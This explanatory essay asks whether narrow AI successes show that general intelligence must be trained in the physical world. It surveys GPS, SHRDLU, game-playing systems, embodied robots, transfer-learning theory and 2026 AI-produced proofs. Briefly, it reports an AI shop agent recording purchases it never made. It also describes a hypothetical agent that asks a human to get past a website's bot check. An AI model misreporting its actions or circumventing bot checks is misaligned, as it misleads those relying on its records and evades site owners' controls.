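# Does narrow-domain success show that general intelligence must be built in the natural world?

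## What is the argument, and what would make it sound?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have usually done best at the kind of problem their makers built them for, such as playing chess or proving theorems. Language models, which learn by predicting text, are strongest at tasks that consist of text. Humans seem less specialised, at least to other humans. One person can cook, drive, keep accounts and play chess, and learns nearly all of this while living among physical objects and other people. Some researchers infer that an AI system as general as a human must be built in that same setting, and that success at games, proofs or text will not lead to one. If they are right, progress towards general AI depends on robots and on models that learn directly from the world, rather than on larger language models.

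A domain, in this debate, is a class of problems with its own inputs, possible actions and standard of success. In Go, the input is a board position, the action is a legal move and the standard is winning. Household chores also have all three, but they are less clearly defined. A narrow system performs well only in the domain it was built or trained for. A general intelligence can succeed, or learn to succeed, across a very wide range of domains, though researchers dispute which ones the range must include. The difference is a matter of degree. The entry on narrow AI at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, describes large language models as fairly general, because text is a large domain, but less general than a human.

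Some domains are symbolic, meaning that someone could write down their states and moves completely. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Brown University, gave a test in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient. Two people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. Sweeping belongs to the natural world, the physical and social environment in which humans live, perceive and act. Ordinary text falls between the two. It consists of symbols, as Othello notation does, but it describes things outside itself incompletely. A list of Othello moves fixes the position of every disc, whereas a page about a kitchen leaves out most of the kitchen. Text therefore counts here as a textual domain, separate from the symbolic ones.

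### Driving a car and getting a car driven

*Real-world domain*, an entry by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online reference work Arbital, distinguishes two ways the natural world can enter a problem. In a realistic domain, such as driving a car, time is continuous, the sensors are imperfect, a deer may wander onto the road and a tyre may burst. Yet an ordinary robotic driver handles all of this by steering, accelerating and braking. The real-world domain covers all of reality and allows any action that works. Only in this domain could the robot instead run a hedge fund and use the profits to hire a human driver, because no list of driving actions contains that option.

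Software agents have begun to work in this second way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, described how a company called Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of shops and cafés. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offer. People do the physical work that the agents cannot. Results have been uneven. In a trial with about 25 journalists, an agent facing dozens of requests at once lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

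An agent with no body can therefore act in the real-world domain, though not yet very profitably. It is less clear how much competence in the natural world this shows, since the barista supplies the skill with the coffee machine. Similarly, someone who cannot drive can still get across town by paying for a taxi. Much of what follows depends on whether a general intelligence must be able to do such tasks itself or only get them done.

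### The inference in steps

Laid out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. AI systems have succeeded only in the domain their makers built them for.
2. The reason is that what a system learns in a domain does not carry outside it.
3. Human general intelligence is competence over the natural world.
4. So a system as general as a human must be built in the natural world.

Step 1 is an observation, and the usual examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Step 2 is an explanation of that observation, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. Other explanations fit step 1 just as well. A chess program has no camera or wheels, so it would fail at driving no matter what it had learned. Its makers also never tried to make it drive.

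The conclusion follows only if step 2 covers every kind of training outside the natural world, alone or in combination, including kinds that nobody has tried. The conclusion would fail if a mixture of text, mathematics, programming and simulated environments could equip a system to handle physical problems, even if no single ingredient was sufficient. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that this competence comes from learning and that engineers could not write it in by hand.

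A further difficulty, which proponents seldom address, is that the natural world contains many domains. Folding laundry, driving in snow and calming an angry customer have different inputs, actions and standards of success. If learning never transferred between domains, a robot that had learned to fold laundry would be no closer to driving, and building it in the natural world would produce one more narrow system. Proponents therefore need a version of step 2 in which learning transfers widely between domains in the natural world but not into them from outside. That could be true, since physical tasks share gravity, friction and solid objects, which chess lacks. But the failure of chess programs at everything except chess is poor evidence for such a specific claim about which domains resemble each other.

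### Three conclusions that go under one name

"Built in the natural world" can mean three things. The competence claim is that a general intelligence must be able to solve problems in the natural world. The training claim is that it must learn from data or experience of that world, not from symbols or text alone. The embodiment claim is that it must learn by acting in that world through a body.

Step 3 supports the competence claim on its own, more or less by definition. Spiegel's essay in The Gradient similarly holds that any complete definition of general intelligence has to include tasks such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. Anyone who accepts that definition accepts the competence claim, but the definition doesn't show how a system could become able to do those tasks.

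The training claim needs steps 2 and 3 together. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives a version of it that concerns meaning. A system trained on text learns that "fire" goes with "heat", "danger" and "smoke", but it does not learn what fire is by interacting with it, so, on this account, it does not represent what the word means. The paper adds that multimodal training, which mixes text with images and other data, had not closed this gap in systems documented up to early 2026. However, this version is about what a system represents, while the step-by-step inference is about which problems a system can solve. And if interaction would close the gap but images do not, then this is an argument for the embodiment claim rather than the training claim.

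The four steps do not establish the embodiment claim without another premise, that recordings of the world, however many, cannot replace acting in it. The opposite view dates from the beginning of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, and thought its teachers need not worry much about legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to show that education requires only some means of two-way communication between teacher and pupil. But Keller had a body and a sense of touch, so her case is better evidence against the need for eyes and ears than against the need for a body.

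### Sufficient is not necessary

If a system trains in the natural world and then performs well there, its success shows that such training was sufficient, given everything else about the system, but not that it was necessary, because different training might have produced the same result. The same holds for every success in narrow AI. Training on chess produced good chess, but that alone doesn't show what training on something else would have produced.

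The literature on bodies gives the clearest example of moving from the claim that one route to intelligence works to the claim that it is the only route. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report of a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, notes that humans and animals are the only agreed examples of intelligent agents and that all of them have bodies. It calls these cases existence proofs that embodiment may play a crucial role, and adds that there is a continuum from complex behaviour in octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to the more advanced behaviour of humans. It then hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It is fair to present this as a hypothesis, but an existence proof shows only that one route is possible, and no number of them can rule out other routes. Every agreed example also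 came from biological evolution, which had no way of producing a mind without a body, so they would all have bodies whether or not bodies were necessary for intelligence.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) make this objection directly and try to show that another route exists. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent needs grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it stands for, to have all four, but that it could get this grounding in a digital environment that responds consistently to its actions. Their example, which is similar to Yudkowsky's hedge-fund robot but without the car, is a language model told to earn a certain sum in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small software tools online, compares the returns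 from each, and asks a cooperative human to transfer money or get past a website's check for bots.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "embodiment" differently. For Ma and Narayanan it means spatial presence in the physical world. Fellous and colleagues allow an embodied system to be simulated, so long as it has something like a body and acts in a feedback loop with its surroundings. An agent that learned entirely inside a physics simulator would be embodied in the second sense but not the first. The main disagreement is about the competence claim. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body but reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. Someone with Spiegel's definition will reject that reply, since an agent that cannot untie a knot has failed part of the test. Ma and Narayanan also concede that AI will probably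 arise first from embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build, so the natural world may be the easier route even if it is not necessary.

### What would count as evidence

Let N be the hypothesis that a system needs training on the natural world to reach human-level generality. By Bayes' rule, an observation should raise the probability of N only if it is more likely when N is true than when N is false. The figures below are invented to illustrate this and are not estimates. Each row starts from a prior probability of 0.5 for N.

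| Observation | Probability if N is true | Probability if N is false | Probability of N afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow system succeeds in its own domain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| A system without natural-world training passes a test in the natural world | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| The same system fails that test | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69 |

In the first row, success in a system's own domain is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the probability stays at 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5. A thousand more successes of the same kind would not change it. In the second row, the probability becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 0.14, and in the third it becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or about 0.69.

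Passing changes the estimate more than failing does, and something like this asymmetry is realistic because a system can fail for many reasons unrelated to N. It may be too small or poorly trained, or it may lack a suitable connection to the cameras and motors. Three independent failures would take the estimate to about 0.92, but failures by three models of similar size with similar training data are not independent, so the true shift would be smaller. A failure is informative only if the system could have passed. A chess program that cannot receive camera images is certain to fail at driving whether N is true or false, so its failure belongs with the first row of the table.

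*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, draws a sounder inference from narrow success. Researchers had aimed at general intelligence since the 1950s and had produced chess programs, a quiz champion and self-driving cars, each able to do little else. The post argues that anyone who had some confidence in 1956 that general intelligence was feasible should have become less confident. This reasoning works because decades of narrow results were less likely if general intelligence was easy to build than if it was hard. But the results are evidence about how hard general intelligence is to build, and they leave open which kind of training would produce it. Language models developed since then have a wider range, which is a reason to raise that confidence again.

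### What exactly has to carry over

Step 2 is about what a system has learned, but a learning method can also move from one domain to another. In transfer of method, engineers reuse a learning algorithm in a new domain, and the system learns from scratch. In transfer of learning, the system carries over something it has already learned, such as its trained weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts).

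Transfer of learning contradicts step 2, at least for the pair of domains in question, but transfer of method does not. If one algorithm learns Go from games of Go and chess from games of chess, the algorithm is general, but each resulting player may still be narrow. A proponent of the inference can accept this and ask for the algorithm to be run in the natural world next. Anyone assessing a claim that an AI method "generalises" therefore needs to check what stayed fixed and what the system learned anew.

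The check requires a comparison with a system trained on the target alone. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning*, a survey of 232 works, He and Xu (2026) define transfer as using source knowledge to improve learning on the target. Negative transfer means doing worse than the target-only system given the same target budget, whether engineers measure that budget in demonstrations, computing or human time. A robot's success after pretraining on web images does not by itself show transfer, because the robot might have succeeded without the pretraining. The survey sorts what is transferred into data, representations, parameters and policies, models and simulators, and task conditioning, which means steering a fixed model with a goal, an instruction or an example.

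The definition of general intelligence includes the ability to learn to succeed, which complicates the argument. One commenter on the 2014 post suggested that the nearest thing to a general intelligence might be a module for acquiring skills, which has no particular expertise itself but produces specialists on demand. Such a system could be trained on purely symbolic data and then master a kitchen within a week of first encountering one. Whether it satisfies the training claim depends on whether that week counts as part of its training. It would have had to learn from the natural world eventually, but its builders would not have needed the natural world to build it.

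### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory has a standard result on when success in one domain should carry to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes. Their example is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users, the source domain, and then has to work for a new user, the target domain. For them a domain is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the right label for each, a narrower notion than the one used above. For any classifier h in a chosen class of classifiers, the bound is:

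target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence measures how much the two domains differ in ways that classifiers in this class can detect. Any two classifiers disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. It is large when the two domains require conflicting answers, so that no classifier in the class does well on both.

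To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. The error rate of h on the target is at most the error rate of h* there plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. When researchers estimate the divergence from a finite sample, they add a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

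Suppose, with invented figures again, that the filter has a source error of 0.04, the divergence is 0.60 and λ is 0.16. The bound on target error is 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.50, which is no better than a coin toss guarantees. If the engineers cut the source error to 0.01, the filter makes a quarter as many mistakes on the old users' mail, but the bound falls only to 0.47. If they instead kept the source error at 0.04 and found a source closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.10 and a λ of 0.02, the bound would be 0.11. The defensible part of the inference from narrow success is that when domains are far apart, getting better at one guarantees very little about the other.

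A weak guarantee does not prove failure, because the bound is an upper limit and the filter in the example might do far better than 0.47 on the new user's mail. A high λ could prove failure, since λ is the lowest combined source and target error that any classifier in the class can reach. If λ is 0.16, a filter with a source error of 0.01 must have a target error of at least 0.15. To use this against transfer from text to the natural world, someone would have to show that no single system of the relevant kind can do well at both. That is hard to believe of systems in general, since humans can both read novels and cook dinner. A larger class of classifiers can only lower λ, but it can also only raise the divergence because it contains more pairs that might disagree, so more flexible models do not automatically tighten the bound.

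Ben-David and colleagues also considered learners that mix data from both domains. If training gives weight α to errors on the target and 1 − α to errors on the source, the mixed error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ). In the spam example, this bound is 0.46 with no weight on the target and 0.23 with equal weights. Putting most of the weight on a few target examples is risky, though, because small samples can mislead. The best mixture depends on how much data each domain offers and how far apart the domains are. A modest amount of natural-world data may therefore be useful as a supplement to other data, without the whole system having to be built in the natural world.

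The bound applies more loosely to systems that act. He and Xu use its terms to diagnose robot failures and warn against treating it as a guarantee. A robot that knocks over a cup must then deal with the spill, and such errors compound, whereas a spam filter's mistake does not change the next email. The bound also assumes that both domains have the same inputs and outputs. A chess program and a kitchen robot share neither, so the divergence between their domains is undefined until someone builds a common interface for them.

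## What happened when AI methods built for one domain were taken to another?

In early AI, a programmer had to build the common interface between domains by hand. The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957, shows how much work that could be. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in propositional logic, and all its methods and knowledge were specific to that task. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) explains that GPS kept its problem-solving procedure separate from the descriptions of individual problems, so the same procedure could be used on many of them.

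GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked the most important difference and chose an operator, an allowed action, that would reduce it. If the operator did not yet apply, GPS treated that obstacle as a new problem and worked on it the same way. In Laird and Rosenbloom's example, a traveller in Pittsburgh wants to reach an office in California. The main difference is a distance of over 2,000 miles, so the operator is a flight. The traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so getting there and buying one become the next problems.

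This procedure is not specific to logic or travel, and GPS solved a variety of puzzles with it. But GPS could not choose how to describe a puzzle. A programmer had to write out the states and operators for each one, and a good description could contain much of the insight needed to solve it. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The last column gives T = 0 with 1 to carry. In the next column, L + L + 1 must end in R, so R is odd. A solver can use that shortcut only if its description of the puzzle includes carries and odd and even numbers. Otherwise it has to try even values of R as well.

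The method therefore moved between domains without carrying any learned content. Laird and Rosenbloom name STRIPS, a planning program of 1971, as its classic descendant, and researchers in California used STRIPS to plan the movements of Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A technique developed on logic exercises was thus used in the natural world, although only in a few specially prepared rooms and with people again writing the operators. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his later career working on the inflexibilities that kept GPS and related programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

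### Adding more toy worlds

Around 1970, Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed a table of toy blocks in typed English and moved the blocks on request. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) explained that understanding language takes knowledge of the world. For example, if two men want to take some girls to the cinema but "they" have no money, a reader assumes that "they" means the men, because the person who invites usually pays. Nobody could give a program all the knowledge people use in conversation, so Winograd gave SHRDLU deep knowledge of a very small domain.

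Within that domain the results were impressive. When Winograd told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, the program worked out what "one" and "it" referred to. He defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program built one. However, it could not determine whether a pyramid can support another pyramid. It searched the scene for an example and found none. Its stacking routines would have failed on two pyramids, but it could not use them to answer a question.

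The blocks world was a symbolic domain, like Othello, although it looked like a small piece of the natural world. The robot arm was a picture on a television screen, and the whole scene was described by a list of facts, such as that a certain object was a block, was red and supported another.

In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Winograd's colleagues Minsky and Papert (1972) proposed to build many "micro-worlds" like his blocks world and eventually connect them, hoping to progress to the real world. Their best argument was that experts also think with simple models that are strictly false. An engineer may first treat a machine as perfectly rigid and frictionless, and calculate that it offers infinite resistance at one frequency. That is absurd, but the engineer recognises it as the sign of a resonance and changes to a model with damping. Common sense might likewise consist of many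 small models, together with knowledge of when each one misleads. Minsky and Papert did not expect this to be quick, since they estimated that the common sense needed to get to the airport could fill a small book.

Nobody managed to combine the micro-worlds, and Winograd soon stopped work on SHRDLU. In the late 1980s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that the researchers had failed because they confused a universe with a world. A universe is a set of interrelated facts, which physicists can model piece by piece. A world, such as business or the theatre, is an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that makes sense only against a background of shared human concerns. People need to understand everyday life before they can understand business or the theatre, so everyday life is not the sum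 of such worlds. The blocks world lacked this background of shared concerns, and adding more micro-worlds could not supply it.

They also doubted that anyone could write the background down. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them skilfully without forming anything like a theory of physics. By the time they wrote, Winograd had "lost faith" in AI and was teaching the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, one of their main sources, to computer science students.

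This explains well why hand-written common sense failed, but it gives only limited support to the idea that general intelligence must be built in the natural world. The Dreyfuses criticized the use of explicit facts and rules, and they regarded neural networks, which learn from examples, as a viable alternative. Modern language models easily work out who is short of money in the cinema example, though nobody gave them a rule about who pays. SHRDLU may have failed to grow because its domain was too small or because its maker had to enter its knowledge by hand. The success of language models suggests that entering knowledge by hand was a large part of the problem.

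### A chess machine and a quiz champion

IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and a six-game match in 1997. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) gives its speed as 100 to 200 million positions per second. Kasparov wrote that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. Very little of Deep Blue was of use outside chess. Its custom chips generated legal chess moves and scored positions by features that the engineers had chosen with grandmasters' help.

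Chess hardware is fast partly because it exploits facts that hold only in chess. In the 1950s Newell noticed that between 4,000 and 5,000 different legal moves can arise in a game. Laird and Rosenbloom say this observation led, some twenty years later, to the move generator of the chess machine HiTech, which stored all those moves in hardware and tested them in parallel. Nobody could draw up such a list for driving. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that Deep Blue couldn't even play draughts.

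Deep Blue is a popular example of narrow AI, but it provides little evidence about whether learning transfers. People had supplied nearly all of its chess knowledge, so it had learned hardly anything that could be tried in another domain. Its basic search procedure was more portable, and programs for other board games used versions of it.

Watson, a later IBM system, beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then tried to adapt it to medicine. Shadbolt reports that this produced assistants for routine tasks but did not replicate accomplished physicians, and attributes the difficulty to the changes of task and context in a physician's work. A quiz and a patient's notes are both text, so much of the difficulty arose within text. This makes Watson a harder case for anyone who blames narrowness on the gap between symbols and the physical world.

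### From Go to chess, and from chess to proofs

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, far too many for a search like Deep Blue's. AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search, as Halina (2021) describes in *Insightful artificial intelligence*. A policy network suggested promising moves. It learned from 28.4 million positions in games by human professionals until it could predict the next move 56% of the time, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, because a network trained on many positions from the same game tended to memorise who had won.

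AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. Its successors use a slightly simpler version. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the continuations tried so far through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network initially gave that move. N is the number of visits to all moves from this position, N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose after 100 visits, move A has 80 visits, an average result of 0.55 and a P of 0.6, while move B has 20 visits, an average of 0.50 and a P of 0.3. If c is 1.5, A scores 0.55 + 9/81, or about 0.66, and B scores 0.50 + 4.5/21, or about 0.71. Although A has done better so far, the program looks at B next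 because it has examined B much less.

When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the program uses that estimate to update the averages for every move on the path. After many rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. Halina notes that visit counts are more reliable than averages, which a few unusual results can distort.

In self-play, the program uses this search to choose moves for both sides, then trains its network on the games to predict the visit counts and the eventual winner for each position. Because the search looks ahead, its visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's initial predictions, so training the network to match them improves it. The improved network then makes later searches better. AlphaGo Zero started from random play with only the rules of Go and needed no human games. DeepMind then applied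 this approach more widely.

| System | Domain | What engineers supplied | What the system learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Rules, human games, chosen board features | Policy and value networks | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Rules | One network, from scratch | Beat AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi (Japanese chess), Go | Rules of each game | A separate network for each game | In 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest |
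| MuZero | The same games and 57 Atari video games | A copy of each game to play in | A separate network and world model for each game | Matched AlphaZero at the board games and set records on Atari |
| AlphaProof | Formal mathematics | A proof checker and a network pretrained on code and mathematics | How to find formal proofs | Solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

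To move AlphaZero from Go to chess, DeepMind kept the algorithm, supplied an 8 × 8 board and the rules of chess, and trained a new network from random weights, so nothing learned from Go carried over. MuZero needed less built-in knowledge because it looked ahead using a learned world model rather than the rules. The model predicted the reward and the prospects after a possible move. However, MuZero learned a new model for each game.

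AlphaProof applied a similar method to mathematics, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An unfinished proof replaces the board position, a proof step replaces the move, and the system wins when Lean accepts the proof. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants have nine hours for all six. Unlike AlphaZero, it reused earlier learning, though from code and mathematical text rather than Go.

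### How general was the method?

Yudkowsky and Soares think this history shows methods becoming more general. The algorithm behind AlphaGo led to one that broke records in chess and another that excelled at Atari games, while Deep Blue's design led to no similar successors. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and suggest judging a system by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. They illustrate the difference with two newcomers to a town, Alice, who memorises a route to each shop she needs, and Beth, who studies a map and can find her way anywhere.

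AlphaGo's search can handle Go positions it has never seen, but Halina argues that its learned world model covers only standard Go on a 19 × 19 board. In Tibetan Go, for instance, a player who holds all four corner points earns a bonus. Human players can adjust to this rule, but AlphaGo's networks learned to judge positions under rules without the bonus. Halina contrasts this with insight in animals, which may draw on properties such as weight and rigidity that matter in many different problems.

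The Go variants are a fairer example than a move from shogi to Go, where the network could not accept the new board as input. Halina drew the conclusion about them from how AlphaGo was built and trained, not from a match. That conclusion concerns what the program had learned. The training method could presumably handle Tibetan Go after another round of self-play, so Halina's view and that of Yudkowsky and Soares can both be right.

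A further objection is that the method worked in new domains because they suited it so well. Board games have exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games quickly and determine the result of each one. MuZero partly answers this objection, as it learned to look ahead without being given the rules. But it still needed a copy of the game to practise in and a score to aim for. Its first commercial use, compressing YouTube videos, also made practice easy and had a measurable target. AlphaProof similarly relies on the proof checker Lean to verify its proofs.

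Most household chores lack these advantages. A robot cannot wash ten million plates overnight, it breaks some of the plates it washes, and nobody has written a program that reliably decides whether a kitchen is tidy. A good simulator would help with the first two problems, but someone has to build it, and what the robot learns in it may not carry over to real plates. The method is therefore much more general than Deep Blue's, but mainly across problems where practice is fast, mistakes do little damage, and success is easy to check. This limit also applies to some symbolic domains, such as novel writing, where there is no clear test of whether the result is good.

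### Robots built in the natural world from the start

If building a system in the natural world is what makes it general, methods developed for robots there should have transferred to new domains more easily than methods developed for chess. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building such robots in the mid-1980s. He held that perception and movement were the hard part of intelligence and that engineers should solve them first. His robots had no central planner and no complete map of their surroundings. Several simple behaviours ran at once, each connecting sensors to motors.

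Brooks arranged the behaviours in layers. In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer used sonar to keep the robot away from people and walls. The next layer made it wander by choosing a new direction about every ten seconds, and a third picked out distant places and steered the robot towards them. A higher layer could override signals in the layers below but otherwise left them running, so Allen still dodged obstacles on its way across a room. Brooks's team could get one layer working in a real office before adding another.

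Later robots were more capable. Herbert roamed the laboratory's offices, looking for drinks cans and picking them up, whereas SHRDLU could not have handled even one real block. A sensor in Herbert's hand triggered the grasp when an object came between its fingers, so no other part of the robot had to control the timing. Genghis, a six-legged walker, clambered over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. Other researchers copied particular animals. Shadbolt describes artificial crickets that homed in on a mating call, and robots that took their bearings from polarised light in the sky, as Sahara Desert ants do.

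Brooks's layered robots did not lead to human-level cognition. Engineers designed nearly every behaviour by hand, so the robots operated in the natural world but learned little from it. Each new layer had to work with all the layers below, so adding layers made the interactions harder to manage. A robot that mainly reacts to what its sensors detect also has trouble with tasks that depend on absent things, such as planning next week's meals. In the 1990s Brooks turned to a humanoid robot called Cog, which learned to reach for objects it could see, but the project ended without producing anything close to a child's understanding.

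Brooks's layered design moved between domains, from wheeled robots to walking ones and then to the early Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that his company iRobot launched in 2002. The Roomba can clean a floor, but it is as narrow as a chess program. As with AlphaZero, the method carried over without any learned content, although Brooks's early robots had learned little to begin with.

This record shows that building a system in the natural world is not enough to make it general, but because the robots had little computing power and learned little, it does not show that the natural world is unnecessary. Someone who thinks large-scale learning from physical experience would produce general intelligence can reasonably say that Brooks never tried it. Deep Blue and SHRDLU also learned very little, so their narrowness is equally poor evidence about what learning in a symbolic domain can achieve.

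### The proofs of 2026

In late 2026, general AI models solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics and computer science. The first was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster algorithms were known, but their number of steps still grew exponentially with n, and the hypothesis was that this was unavoidable. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). It came with a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n)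 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, according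 to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Because a person with a body did part of the work, the proof is a less clear example than the 3-SAT algorithm of what a model can do alone.

These results rule out one strong form of the embodiment claim, that a system must learn through a body to reach the highest level of abstract reasoning, since Claude has never stacked blocks or counted apples by hand. A weaker form could still be true, because human mathematics may depend on physical experience that the models inherited from people's writing. The results also don't refute the competence claim, because proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that a system can do a physical task such as untying a knot.

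The models that produced the 2026 proofs were already general, so their success is not a case of a narrow system generalising. Developers pretrain such models on an enormous range of text, including mathematics, programs, novels and recipes, and then train them further on many kinds of task. A narrow system would have generalised if, for example, a program trained only on formal proofs had turned out to be good at office work. AlphaProof was closer to that kind of specialist, and it stayed within formal mathematics. In 2026 nearly the reverse happened, as broad systems reached the top of a symbolic domain. Their breadth may have helped, but how much it helped cannot be determined from the proofs, which come with no comparison to an otherwise identical model trained on mathematics alone.

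The models very probably did not learn from text alone either. The companies do not publish the full mix of training data for their internal models, but OpenAI's main models have accepted images since GPT-4 in 2023, and Claude has done so since 2024, which requires training on images. Photographs seem unlikely to help with 3-SAT, though diagrams might help with other parts of mathematics. The proofs therefore show that a system can reach this level without a body, but not whether it could do so without being trained on images.

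## Why do some researchers hold that the natural world must come first?

Researchers who want AI to start from the natural world argue for it in several ways, and few base their case on chess programs and early robots. Some say that a system that cannot handle physical tasks is not general, whatever else it can do. Others say that designs succeed by matching the world they work in. Still others point out that every agreed example of general intelligence has a body, or that the world offers a learner far more than text does. One can accept any of these arguments and reject the rest, and they support different conclusions.

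### Sweeping a floor on paper

In The Gradient, Spiegel contrasts Othello, which people can play on paper, with sweeping a floor, which they cannot do on paper. He uses the contrast partly to argue about what counts as general, but he also concludes from it that physical tasks require some conception of the world beyond what people can say about it. He leaves open whether that conception would be a world model or something simpler, such as a value function, which scores situations by how well they are likely to turn out.

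The sweeping example combines a point about bodies with a point about learning. Paper cannot sweep a floor because it has no arms, and that would be true even if someone could write down every fact about sweeping. A computer controls any robot that does sweep floors, and it works entirely on numbers, which it receives from the sensors and sends to the motors. So symbol manipulation can sweep a floor if the computer is connected to a camera and a broom. Spiegel's stronger point is that people cannot say exactly how hard they press on a broom, so a system that learns only from what they say may never find the right numbers. That is plausible, but it is a claim about learning, which a definition of "general" cannot settle.

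*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) answers that generality is the wrong target because humans don't have it either. Evolution adapted people to survive in the physical world, and they overestimate the range of their abilities because they cannot perceive what lies outside it. Chess feels harder than walking to people but proved much easier for computers, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox. On this view, Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer very difficult to write a program that beats him.

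Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, since a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, but nobody would live long enough to work out one of Stockfish's chess moves that way.

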